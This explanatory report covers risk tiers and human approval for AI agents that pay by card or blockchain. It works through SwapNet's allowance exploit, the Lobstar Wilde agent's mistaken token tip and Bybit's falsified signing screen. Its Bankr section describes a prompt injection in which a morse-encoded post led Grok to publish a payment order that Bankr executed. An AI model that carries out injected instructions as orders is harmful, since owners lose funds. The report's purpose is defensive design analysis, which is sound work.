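# Risk tiers and human approval for AI agents that make payments and blockchain transactions

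## How an AI agent pays and where a person can approve

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through software tools. With access to a payment card, a brokerage account or a cryptocurrency wallet, it can buy goods, place trades and send money for a person or a firm. These services are new. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that in a single week of June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced card payments by agents inside OpenAI's models, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began allowing agents to pay and invest.

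*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Instead of ordering each payment, the user states a goal and some constraints, and software works out which payment to make. A language model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, while payment systems execute exactly what they receive, and past a certain point nobody can recall the money. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore propose three layers. The agent forms a plan in the first, fixed rules decide in the second whether the payment may go ahead, and the money moves in the third. They would confine the language model's variable output to the first layer. Human approval, meaning a person's explicit consent to a particular transaction before it goes through, belongs in the second.

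### A purchase by card

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy hiking boots for under $150, delivered by Friday. The agent searches shops, reads product pages and reviews, and picks a pair. Reading these pages exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent can then make the wrong purchase even if every later step works correctly.

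The agent's plan ends in a proposed transaction, with a merchant, a price and a delivery address. If the service asks for human approval, the user then gets a transaction preview, which is whatever the approver sees about the transaction before consenting. The preview is sometimes the shop's own checkout page and sometimes an agent-written summary, in which the agent proposing the purchase describes it in ordinary language. If that agent has been misled, it also writes the description that should expose its mistake.

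Once the user consents, the agent needs a credential to pay with. Card networks provide one by issuing a token that stands in for the card number. Mastercard's token ties a specific agent to a consumer's account and to what that consumer has authorised, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). By April 2026, Visa's public rules expressly covered agent transactions, and FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* notes that they require both identity verification and such a token. Providers of agent payments must also register with Visa and verify the user's instruction, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

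The merchant's bank then sends the request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which accepts or declines it. European and British law may also require strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity with two independent factors. Card networks authorise every payment separately, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count as a drawback for agents that make many tiny payments. Separate authorisation is useful for supervising an agent, though, because the issuing bank can refuse each purchase.

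The banks then settle the payment, but the user can still dispute the charge. A successful dispute leaves the original payment in place, and the network's rules require the merchant or a bank to cover the refund. A Mastercard spokesperson told Payments Dive that consumers should expect the same dispute resolution whether a person or an AI agent pays. American Express has gone further and promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports. Chargebacks911, which has an interest in the matter because it sells dispute services to merchants, warns that how contested agent purchases will be handled remains largely unsettled. If a user authorised the agent but never wanted the boots it bought, the dispute fits neither ordinary theft nor an ordinary change of mind.

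### The same purchase on a blockchain

The shop could also take payment in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. A blockchain records who owns which tokens, and many computers keep that shared record in agreement without a bank in the middle. Each account is controlled with a secret key. Signing a transaction means authorising it with that key so that the network will accept it. A wallet is the software or device that holds the keys and signs. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) calls signing authority a bearer asset because whoever has the key has the funds, whereas a bank can cancel a card token.

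Alqithami divides an agent's blockchain transaction into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute and verify. In the boots example, the agent reads the user's balances and the shop's price, works out what the user can afford, and builds a transaction. At the authorisation stage, a wallet can simulate the transaction on a copy of the ledger and list the expected changes in the user's balances. Once the person approves, the wallet signs the transaction, which then goes to the network and waits to be included in a block. On public networks, strangers can read the waiting transaction and place trades around it that worsen the user's price. Finally, the agent or its owner verifies the result by comparing it with the plan.

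The preview matters more for blockchain transactions, because few people can read the raw code. Signing a transaction without being able to read its contents is called blind signing. A readable screen can also show false information, as it did to the approvers in the Bybit theft.

Many payments also involve smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold and move assets. If the user's wallet holds a different token from the one the shop accepts, the agent must first trade it through an exchange. The exchange is a smart contract, and it can't take tokens from the wallet until the owner grants it a token allowance. An allowance permits another account or contract to take tokens from the wallet later, often without limit. A single purchase may therefore require three transactions: an allowance, a trade and a payment. *How to revoke smart contract allowances/token approvals*,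 a guide from the wallet maker MetaMask, treats some allowance as a necessary part of using such exchanges, so a rule that forbids all allowances would prevent much ordinary trading.

Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that banks can often reverse a conventional payment sent to the wrong recipient, while nobody can change a transaction that the blockchain has accepted. They add, however, that stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate tokens, and that exchanges can sometimes stop a thief from converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The victim then depends on a company acting before the thief moves the funds elsewhere. No rule comparable to a card dispute entitles the victim to a refund.

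### Four points of control

A person can intervene in this sequence by approving each transaction, setting limits beforehand, stopping a delayed transaction, or reviewing transactions afterwards.

Approving each transaction lets a person refuse a specific payment to a specific recipient more precisely than any general rule can, but it also requires the most attention. Alqithami warns that previews can be long and technical, that people have to read them quickly in fast markets, and that constant approval limits how much an agent can usefully do. Davidovic and Tourpe want human approval for high-value or high-risk payments but don't consider it sufficient where failures happen quickly or in clusters. Waiting for approval can also do harm, since a late payment may leave a firm short of cash or spoil a hedge.

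Setting limits beforehand lets a person decide earlier and more calmly what the agent may do. A spending cap restricts how much the agent may spend per transaction, session or day, and an allowlist names the only recipients, contracts or assets it may deal with. A policy engine, which is software outside the agent, can check each transaction against these rules and allow, delay, refer or block it. The user may also sign a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy or pay. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, and notes that software can easily check whether a recipient is on a list but not whether paying that recipient is appropriate. Owners may also overlook how rules combine. In the design described in *AESP* (2026), a payment goes through if any active policy permits it, so one generous policy that the owner has forgotten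 can override several strict ones.

A delay between authorisation and execution gives someone time to cancel a transaction. Some multisignature wallets, which release funds only after a set number of keyholders have signed, offer this delay as a time lock. It protects against a bad transaction only if someone is notified and understands the transaction before time runs out. A delay suits a large transfer to a new recipient better than a trade whose price will be out of date in a minute. Davidovic and Tourpe argue for "kill switches" that halt an agent's payments before they become final, though a badly designed switch can itself become a single point of failure or let an attacker shut the service down.

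Reviewing a payment after it is made can recover the money only if someone has the power to return it. A cardholder who finds a bad charge on a statement may be able to dispute it. On a blockchain, an owner who finds a bad transaction can protect the remaining funds by cancelling the agent's permissions, revoking allowances and moving the funds to a new key, but these steps do not recover what was already sent.

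### From read-only analysis to autonomous signing

Alqithami's survey of 317 studies, systems and standards sorts the ways agents connect to blockchains into five patterns, based on how much authority the agent has. The points of control are in different places in each pattern.

| Pattern | What the agent may do | Where a person has control | Main risk in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only analytics | Read blockchain data and report | Makes every transaction personally | False, stale or biased data |
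| Simulation and intent generation | Propose a transaction and preview its effects | Approves each transaction | The user approves an unsafe or misleading proposal |
| Delegated execution | Act within a narrow, revocable permission | Sets limits beforehand, can revoke them | Gaps in the limits, or ways around them |
| Autonomous signing | Obtain signatures without approval of each transaction | Sets broad policy, monitors, can halt signing | Someone takes over the agent or its keys |
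| Multi-agent workflows | Propose, check and execute as separate agents, under a voting rule | Sets the voting rule, reviews the record | The agents collude |

The biggest change for the user comes between the second pattern and delegated execution, when the user approves rules instead of individual transactions. Autonomous signing also runs without a person approving each payment. In delegated execution, the agent typically signs with a restricted key, and the user's account is a smart contract that rejects anything beyond the key's limits. An attacker who takes over the agent can take only what those limits allow. Autonomous signing gives the agent more freedom and relies more on protected signing services, monitoring and policy engines that run outside the blockchain.

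Alqithami ranks multi-agent workflows highest in authority and risk. That ranking is open to question, because no agent in such a system can move money alone, and one compromised agent may do less damage than a compromised autonomous signer. The patterns can also be combined. For example, an owner could let an agent pay known suppliers up to $50 by itself and require human approval for everything else. A risk tier is a class of transactions that all get the same treatment, such as immediate execution, delay or human approval, so this arrangement has two tiers.

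### What makes a transaction risky

Sorting transactions into tiers by amount is simple but misses many risks. A $500 payment is minor for an account that holds $100,000 but would nearly empty one that holds $600. The policy engine in *AESP* therefore checks the balance that would remain as well as the payment amount. A per-payment limit that would stop one payment of $5,000 can also let through the same total as fifty payments of $100.

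A mistaken payment does less harm if it can be reversed. Paying $300 by card, where the charge can be disputed, is less risky than sending $300 in tokens to a stranger. A payment to an unfamiliar recipient is also more likely to be a mistake, because prompt injection and ordinary errors both tend to produce payments to someone new. But an unfamiliar recipient is only a warning sign. Honest suppliers are also new at first, and payments to known recipients can go wrong if the recipients change their details or lose control of their accounts.

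When a transaction grants a permission, the amount moved today matters less than what the permission allows later: which assets it covers, how much of them, who can use it, and when it expires. An allowance of 150 tokens for one trade and an unlimited allowance with no end date may differ by only one number in the transaction's code.

The most far-reaching transactions change who controls the account or its limits. They may add a keyholder to a multisignature wallet, transfer a smart contract to a new owner, or raise the agent's own spending cap. Such a transaction can cost nothing beyond the network fee, yet every later safeguard depends on it. *AESP* requires human authorisation, up to a biometric check, for any change that broadens an agent's permissions. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) proposes rules for agents' wallets under which payments to personal accounts go only to listed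 payees, no untrusted party keeps an allowance after the transaction, and the wallet keeps ownership of its contracts.

### An allowance that moved nothing and cost $13 million

Matcha Meta is a trading app that compares prices across several exchange services, one of which was SwapNet. By default, the app limited each service to a one-time use of the customer's tokens. Customers could switch this protection off and grant an allowance, often an unlimited one, directly to SwapNet's smart contracts. Revoke.cash's *SwapNet Hack* explains that a flaw let anyone make those contracts move tokens that customers had allowed them to use. An attacker exploited it on 25 January 2026. Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* reports that eighteen people lost a total of $13.43 million, including about $13.34 million lost by one person. DL News quoted security researcher Weilin Li as calling it the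 largest approval attack Li had seen, excluding phishing.

These were people using an app, and Matcha Meta mentioned no AI agent in its account of the incident. But an agent that trades for its user could propose the same allowance as a routine step, and a check on the amount would pass it. Granting an allowance leaves the owner's balance unchanged and only records in the token's smart contract that another address may take up to a certain number of the owner's tokens. The theft happens in a later transaction that the owner neither proposes nor signs, so a spending cap or delay that the wallet applies to its own transactions does not apply to it.

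Review afterwards had little chance of preventing the thefts. The first came about 24 seconds after the exposure, or twelve blocks on the Base network. SwapNet paused its contracts on Base 45 minutes later, but by then the attacker had stolen from 17 more people across three blockchains. The danger lasts when an attacker moves more slowly, because allowances have no expiry date and stay in force even after the user disconnects the wallet from a site, as the ethereum.org guide *How to revoke token access* warns. According to the guide, services ask for unlimited allowances so that the customer approves once and pays one fee.

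That leaves the moment of consent, when the customers did approve the permission. A useful preview has to show that SwapNet's contracts may take every token of this kind, now or later. A line reading "amount: 0" would be accurate but wouldn't help the customer see this. A smaller permission would have helped even an inattentive customer, because an allowance for the exact amount of a trade exposes at most that amount, and only until it is used up. Matcha Meta has since removed the option to turn off one-time approval.

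## Lobstar Wilde and Bankr: losses without human approval

In two incidents later in 2026, AI agents transferred tokens with a quoted value of more than $150,000 each time. No person approved either transfer, whereas the SwapNet customers had consented to the permission through which they lost their tokens. In February, an agent called Lobstar Wilde misjudged its balance and sent a stranger its entire holding of one token as a tip. In May, an attacker led one AI system to publish a sentence that another system, at the payment service Bankr, carried out as a payment order. Two weeks later, someone got into fourteen Bankr wallets, but accounts differ on how.

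### A tip of 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents that use outside tools. He described what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. For several weeks he gave the agent no access to money and let it interact only with him. Then he gave it an account on the social network X, access to trading services, and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced on 20 February 2026 that the agent was to become a millionaire and that he had instructed it to make no mistakes. He also advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do. Neither source mentions a spending cap, an allowlist or any approval step.

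The tokens that the agent gave away came from strangers, not from the $50,000. The strangers had created a memecoin, a token whose price depends almost entirely on attention, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They sent the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and made it the recipient of the trading fees. When people begged for money on X, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a mocking comment.

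On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, which Pash valued at about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR, looked up its balance, and sent all of it, about 52.4 million tokens.

Pash traces the error to a crash earlier that day. The agent's record of recent events was in its running conversation. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk, then condenses the conversation. This time the conversation contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request. The model could not save anything or write a summary, and Pash had to open a new session. The files describing the agent's personality and tools survived. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations, and from these it recovered the habit of tipping but not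 the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. When it checked its balance after its small purchase, it treated the whole balance as what it had just bought.

Pash writes that knowledge of the 5% holding existed only in the lost conversation, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the agent read transcripts of past sessions. If those transcripts recorded earlier balance checks, the agent still had access to the information and failed to use it. In any case, a simple program could have looked up the pre-purchase balance on the public blockchain without relying on the agent's memory.

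HODL FM (2026) quotes a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suspected a misplaced decimal point. Software stores token amounts as whole numbers, and tokens differ in how many of the digits count as decimals. Branch thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL. ChainCatcher reports that it sent 52,439,283, about a thousand times as many.

Pash's explanation, that the agent mistook its balance for the purchase, fits the facts better. Both he and the agent's post describe the amount as the entire holding. His explanation would account for that whatever the balance was, while a thousandfold error would empty the wallet exactly only if it happened to hold a thousand times the intended tip. The log of the transfer command would show which error occurred, but Pash did not include it in his account.

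### From $40,000 to $450,000

Published values for the tip differ by almost a factor of two. In a post that ForkLog (2026) reproduces, the agent put it at "a quarter million dollars", though the same post gives the intended tip as four dollars instead of 4 SOL. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, also gives roughly $250,000 at the time of the transfer. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* gives the same value and adds that the tokens later rose to more than $420,000. However, SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time, and Pash says roughly $450,000. Branch's figure of $366 for 52,439 tokens implies a value of about $366,000 for the whole transfer.

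The price was rising as the story spread, so the figures most likely differ because people multiplied the same number of tokens by prices from different hours. The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor, because the market had too few buyers for a sale of that size. At the quoted price a little later, the same tokens were worth almost $550,000, but neither that nor any of the other reported figures is what they would have sold for.

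Pash ended the day with a gain. The publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR, and the fees went to the agent's wallet, which held more than $300,000 by evening. Some traders wondered whether the mistake was a stunt, but SolanaFloor reports no evidence for that.

### How Grok's reply became a payment order

Bankr lets people trade and send tokens by writing ordinary sentences, including posts on X that tag its account, Bankrbot. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Grok, xAI's language model, answers users from its own X account, so it got a wallet too. In March 2025 a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankr created the token. ForkLog (2025) put Grok's earnings from it at $270,000.

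The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that exchanges with Grok led Bankr to create 17 tokens before its developers stopped it from responding to Grok. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said in an interview quoted by Coinlive that Grok was "not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet". The developers therefore knew of the danger more than a year before anyone exploited it.

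The theft happened on 4 May 2026. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* (2026) describes how someone posted an encoded message on X that contained a payment instruction. Grok decoded it and posted the plain English text in a reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankr's software treated the reply as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, which CryptoSlate valued at $155,000 to $200,000. The original message has disappeared from X, so this account relies on other users' posts and the blockchain's record of the transfer.

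Grok routinely decodes puzzles for strangers, and Bankr is designed to send tokens on written request. The mistake was that Bankr treated whatever an account posted as what its owner wanted. That is a fair assumption about most people, but a poor one about a language model that repeats strangers' words on request. In a statement quoted by BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". However, the attacker never controlled Grok's account and only needed to get Grok to post one sentence.

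Bankr would have had difficulty filtering out the instruction because it arrived as a clear English sentence from an account Bankr recognised. In a typical prompt injection, the agent with access to the money reads the hostile text directly, so a filter might spot it. CryptoSlate suggests that Grok could check decoded text before publishing it, but Bankr's customers would then depend on a safeguard at xAI, which did not run the payment service.

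Bankr also said that it neither had custody of the wallet nor held its keys. But according to the developer documentation for Base, the network where the transfer took place, Bankr stores and manages the keys for its agent wallets. Privy, which supplies wallet infrastructure, says that Bankr uses its server wallets. These statements might be compatible if Bankr can instruct Privy's servers to sign without holding the key itself. Either way, Bankr's software could obtain a signature for Grok's wallet without asking a person.

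### A gift that widened the wallet's rights

Before the theft, the attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique token that served as a membership card. By default, the wallet had only limited ability to make transfers, according to John in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. BeInCrypto reports that the NFT activated the full set of transfer functions.

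Anyone can send a token to a blockchain address without the recipient accepting it. If a service grants extra rights to any wallet that holds a certain token, a stranger can therefore widen a wallet's rights by sending it that token. The gift to Grok's wallet added to its contents, so a check on outgoing amounts would not have detected it. A rule like the one in *AESP* would have required a person to authorise the wider rights at this point, before the attacker had asked for any money.

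It is uncertain how much the gift contributed. Outsiders could see it arrive on the blockchain, but not what it changed in Bankr's software. In its quoted statement, Bankr blamed prompt injection and did not mention the gift. By June 2026, Bankr was telling customers that its original Club NFTs were commemorative collectibles that "do not grant membership". That may already have been true in May, or Bankr may have changed its system after the theft.

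Bankr's developer, 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded block on replies from Grok, but that the latest rewrite left it out. The block was part of the agent's own code, so replacing the agent removed it. A rule in a separate policy engine would have been more likely to survive the rewrite, as would an automatic test that failed whenever Bankr obeyed Grok.

The attacker sold the DRB, and most of the proceeds came back. 0xDeployer said that the attacker had returned 80% and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. At BeInCrypto's valuation of about $174,000, the missing 20% would be nearly $35,000. Cryptopolitan reported instead, in an article republished by the exchange MEXC, that Grok's wallet got everything back, converted into other tokens. 0xDeployer's figure deserves more weight because 0xDeployer was involved and acknowledged that money was still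 missing. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected any suggestion that the attacker had returned the money out of goodwill. It called the case theft and said that he had offered the 80% only after community members obtained his personal details. The recovery thus depended on finding the attacker, which might not have been possible with a more careful thief.

Bankr later put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to optional controls, including restricted access keys for software and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. That switch would have prevented this theft if someone had turned it on for Grok's wallet, but 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so it is unclear who would have done so.

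### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had been "able to access 14 bankr wallets". It had temporarily locked down the service and promised to reimburse all losses. The announcement, reproduced in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), does not give the cause or the total loss.

Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, soon said that the attacker had probably used prompt injection to exploit the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, as had happened on 4 May. He also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. SlowMist's incident database lists the same cause without the "probably", but this is not independent confirmation because SlowMist is Xian's own firm.

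Bankr's earlier statements make a simple repeat of the Grok attack unlikely. If each wallet accepts commands only from the X account it belongs to, a reply from Grok could move money from Grok's wallet but not from fourteen others. Bankr had also just strengthened its block on Grok. For Xian to be right, the block must have failed, and Grok's replies must have had more authority than Bankr had described.

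The word "access" would also fit a breach in which the attacker obtained login sessions, software access keys or the ability to request signatures directly. Base's and Privy's descriptions show that Bankr's wallets depend on centrally run systems where such a breach could happen, but not that one did. Without a technical report from Bankr, there is too little public evidence to choose between these explanations. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the three addresses may have held money from elsewhere.

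### Which rule would have stopped each transfer

| Rule | Lobstar Wilde's tip | Transfer from Grok's wallet | Fourteen Bankr wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in dollars | Yes, if the rule had a price for the token | Yes, if it covered this wallet | Smaller loss if orders went through Bankr's checks |
| Cap as a share of holdings | Yes | Unclear, total holdings not reported | Unclear |
| Allowlist | Yes, but it would also block ordinary tips | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker could change or bypass it |
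| Delay | Only if Pash received an alert in time | Only if someone was able to cancel | Unclear |
| Human approval | Probably, with an accurate preview | Yes, if Grok could not give the approval | Depends on what the attacker controlled |

A dollar cap on each transfer would have been the easiest remedy for Lobstar Wilde. Its normal tips were around $300, and the mistaken one was worth at least $40,000 by any available measure, so any limit between those amounts would have allowed the tips and stopped the mistake. But the cap would have required a price for the token, which was only days old. A policy engine that counts tokens without a known price as worth nothing would have approved the transfer, but one that refers them to a person would have caught it.

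Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* shows that by August 2026 the service had default caps of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Under the daily cap, an attacker would need almost a year to move $174,000. Bankr does not say when it introduced these limits. If they already existed on 4 May, they either did not cover Grok's wallet or did not work. The same caps would have limited the combined loss from the fourteen wallets to $7,000 a day if Bankr's checks had applied to the attacker's orders and the attacker had been unable to raise the limits.

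A cap set as a share of holdings can apply to each token or to the whole wallet, and the choice matters for Lobstar Wilde. An agent that starts with no LOBSTAR and buys some to give away will normally send 100% of its LOBSTAR, so a cap on each token would have blocked harmless tips. As a share of the whole wallet, a $300 tip was less than 1% of the original $50,000, while the mistaken transfer was most of the wallet's value at quoted prices. For Grok's wallet, reports give the amount of DRB taken but not the value of its other holdings, so nobody can calculate what cap would have stopped the theft.

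An allowlist would have stopped both the tip and the transfer from Grok's wallet, because both recipients were strangers. But Lobstar Wilde tipped strangers all day, so an allowlist would have ended that activity too. There was no comparable reason for Grok's wallet to pay anyone new. Bankr offers an allowlist with a waiting period, but leaves it off by default. The waiting period could matter in a breach like that of 19 May, because without it an intruder who can change a customer's settings could add an address to the list and send money to it at once.

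Whether a delay prevents a loss depends on who is watching. Pash was asleep or away for much of the six hours in which his agent was idle after the crash, and he learned of the mistaken tip when people on X began tagging him. An hour's delay with an alert to his phone might have saved the tokens, since he had restarted the agent himself not long before. It is less clear who could have cancelled the transfer on 4 May. Bankr was able to lock down its service on 19 May, so its staff might have stopped a waiting transfer if someone had warned them. Reports do not cover how quickly anyone noticed either Bankr incident.

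Human approval would have required someone to be responsible for Grok's wallet, and apparently nobody was. A service can address this by refusing large transfers from any wallet without a named approver. The approval would also have to come through a channel Grok could not use, because if Bankr had asked for confirmation in a reply on X, the attacker might have got Grok to confirm. CryptoSlate recommends that an assistant only draft the transaction and that the owner approve it in a separate wallet interface. This would also have protected the fourteen customers if the attacker could only send orders to Bankr, but not if the attacker could obtain signatures directly.

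Human approval might have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, depending on what the preview showed Pash. He probably would not have wanted to confirm every $300 tip, but he could have required approval only for transfers above $1,000. If that limit had been applied to the agent's own estimates, this transfer would have gone through without approval, because the agent had estimated its value at about $300. If Pash had been asked to approve it, a summary written by the agent would have repeated the error and given him little reason to refuse. A preview that the wallet compiled from blockchain data would have shown him that 52 million tokens were leaving and that the LOBSTAR balance would fall to zero.

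## The Bybit theft: approvers shown a false screen

A preview that the wallet compiles from blockchain data protects an approver only if nobody has tampered with it. At the exchange Bybit, three people approved a transaction after looking at a preview that attackers had falsified. On 21 February 2025 the exchange lost more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency, including 401,347 ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. No AI agent was involved, but a falsified preview would mislead approvers in the same way if an agent had proposed the transaction.

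The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, to North Korean state hackers. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* describes the legal aftermath of another very large theft, at the exchange Binance in October 2026.

Bybit kept the ether in a multisignature cold wallet, a type meant for reserves that rarely move. Three of the wallet's six keyholders signed the transaction that enabled the theft, according to Curvegrid (2025). They used hardware wallets, small devices that store a key and sign with it so that the key never reaches an ordinary computer. The keyholders prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, which makes widely used multisignature software. The thieves did not steal any keys or break the rule that required three signatures.

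### From a routine transfer to a different transaction

The signers expected to move ether from the cold wallet to a "warm" wallet that Bybit used for everyday business. With Safe's software, one keyholder proposes a transaction on the website and signs it. Safe's servers pass it to the other keyholders, who open it on the same website and sign it too. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can send the transaction to the network.

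The attackers had started with Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's finding that they broke into a developer's laptop on 4 February and used it to get past the login protection on Safe's cloud account. According to Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025), on 18 February they placed two smart contracts of their own on Ethereum, and on 19 February they altered the program that Safe's website sends to visitors' browsers.

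The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarises an interim investigation by the security firm Sygnia. Sygnia found the altered program on every computer Bybit had used to start and sign the transaction, but no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

The website worked normally for Safe's other customers. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), when a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the program set the real transaction aside and sent a different one to the signer's hardware wallet. After the device had signed, the program put the real transaction back and attached the signature to it, so the next signer again saw the expected transfer.

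| | On Safe's website | Sent to the hardware wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Bybit's warm wallet | A contract the attackers had written |
| Type of operation | Ordinary call | Delegate call |
| Amount of ether | The planned transfer | Zero |
| Effect | Moves part of the reserves | Replaces the program that controls the wallet |

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said in a livestream two hours after the theft that the web address was Safe's real one and that the recipient and other details on the page were correct. He said he had not checked the transaction data on the screen of the Ledger hardware wallet.

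Software could have detected the switch before Zhou signed. Each signature was for the attackers' transaction but reached Safe's servers attached to Bybit's original one, and a program can check whether a signature matches a transaction. Rivas and colleagues infer that the servers accepted the mismatch, because the later signers received the original transaction with signatures that were invalid for it. After the theft, Safe added a check that rejects proposals with mismatched signatures.

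### What the hardware wallet could display

Only the device could have shown signers what they were really signing. How much a device can display depends on the model. *What Blind Signing Actually Means* (Marc, 2026) reports that for anything beyond a simple ether transfer, the signers' Ledger devices showed two hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from data, and any change to the data produces a different string. One hash identifies the wallet, so it would have been the same for the real and the false transaction. The other is calculated from the transaction's contents and would have been different, but a signer could notice this only by comparing it with the correct hash, calculated elsewhere.

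Rivas and colleagues also recreated the request on a Trezor Model T, a rival device that lists a transaction's contents field by field. A signer using one could have seen an unfamiliar recipient and a "1" in the operation field, where Bybit's usual ether transfers had a "0". The "1", which stands for a delegate call, would not necessarily have alarmed anyone, because Bybit had deliberately approved a similar delegate call on 14 January to move another token.

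Opinions differ on how much the signers were to blame. Rivas and colleagues write that the signers trusted the website and signed without carefully checking the contents. Marc, whose company makes a free verification app, calls them careful and blames a procedure that gave them nothing reliable to check. Both views can be right. Zhou admits to not reading the device's screen, but if it showed only hashes, reading it would not have helped without a second source. Ledger's *Beyond the Quorum* (2025) argues that the device could have displayed the delegate call and the unknown recipient in plain terms. Ledger was using that argument to advertise its product Ledger Multisig eight months after the theft, so it is weak evidence of what Bybit's signers could have seen in February.

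Ethereum already had a standard intended to prevent blind signing. *EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, describes how to sign data together with a description of its structure. A wallet can then show the user labelled fields, such as recipient and amount, instead of one long string of characters. Safe's transactions use this format.

The EIP-712 format did not help because one operation was nested inside another. Bybit's signers were signing a message that told the Safe contract to carry out an operation. The message's "data" field held an instruction for another contract, encoded in the form that contract expects. EIP-712 identifies this field as a series of bytes but does not describe what the bytes mean. To display the instruction in readable form, a wallet has to know that the bytes are an instruction and how the receiving contract interprets them. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730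 today* (2025) makes the same criticism and recommends a later display standard that gives wallets this information.

Simple decoding might have made the malicious transaction look safer. CertiK points out that the attackers had named their contract's function "transfer" and given it the same inputs as an ordinary token transfer. A wallet that decoded the call by function name alone would have shown a transfer of zero tokens. The signer needed to know what the function did, or at least that a cold wallet had no reason to run an unknown party's code.

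### How a transfer of nothing emptied the wallet

A Safe wallet consists of two smart contracts. The first holds the funds and the address of the second, which contains the wallet's program, including the rule about signatures. This lets owners switch to a new version of the program without moving their money.

A delegate call runs another contract's code on the wallet's own records, whereas an ordinary call runs that code on the other contract's records. Safe's contract checked the three signatures, which were valid, and carried out the delegate call that the signers had unknowingly authorised. The attackers' "transfer" function overwrote the recorded location of the wallet's program instead of moving tokens, so the wallet now ran a program written by the attackers. That program let them withdraw everything without any signature from Bybit.

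According to Crystal Intelligence, the attackers immediately tested their control by withdrawing 90 USDT, a dollar stablecoin, at 14:15 UTC, and a minute later took the 401,347 ETH along with more than 110,000 tokens that represent ether locked up to earn interest. Sygnia found that the attackers put clean code back on Safe's website two minutes after the false transaction went through.

A system that sorted transactions by amount would have put this one in its lowest risk tier, along with the SwapNet allowances. But an allowance exposes only one kind of token, while this transaction handed over the whole wallet.

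The Independent reports that Bybit restored its reserves within 72 hours and that no customer funds were lost. The restored reserves make significant customer losses unlikely, although Andrew Lokenauth, a finance writer quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, expected many victims to suffer them. Bybit itself recovered little. By 20 March 2025, the thieves had converted 86.29% of the stolen ether to bitcoin, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

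### Three approvers and one screen

Requiring several signatures is meant to make a bad transaction unlikely to get through. Suppose each approver misses 20% of bad transactions. If three approvers judge independently and all must agree, the chance that all three miss a bad transaction is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

The multiplication is valid only if the approvers' mistakes are independent. If all three rely on the same screen, whatever misleads the first will also mislead the others, so the extra approvals add no protection. At Bybit, the screen showed a legitimate transfer, so any number of approvers would have approved it, even if they had read every character.

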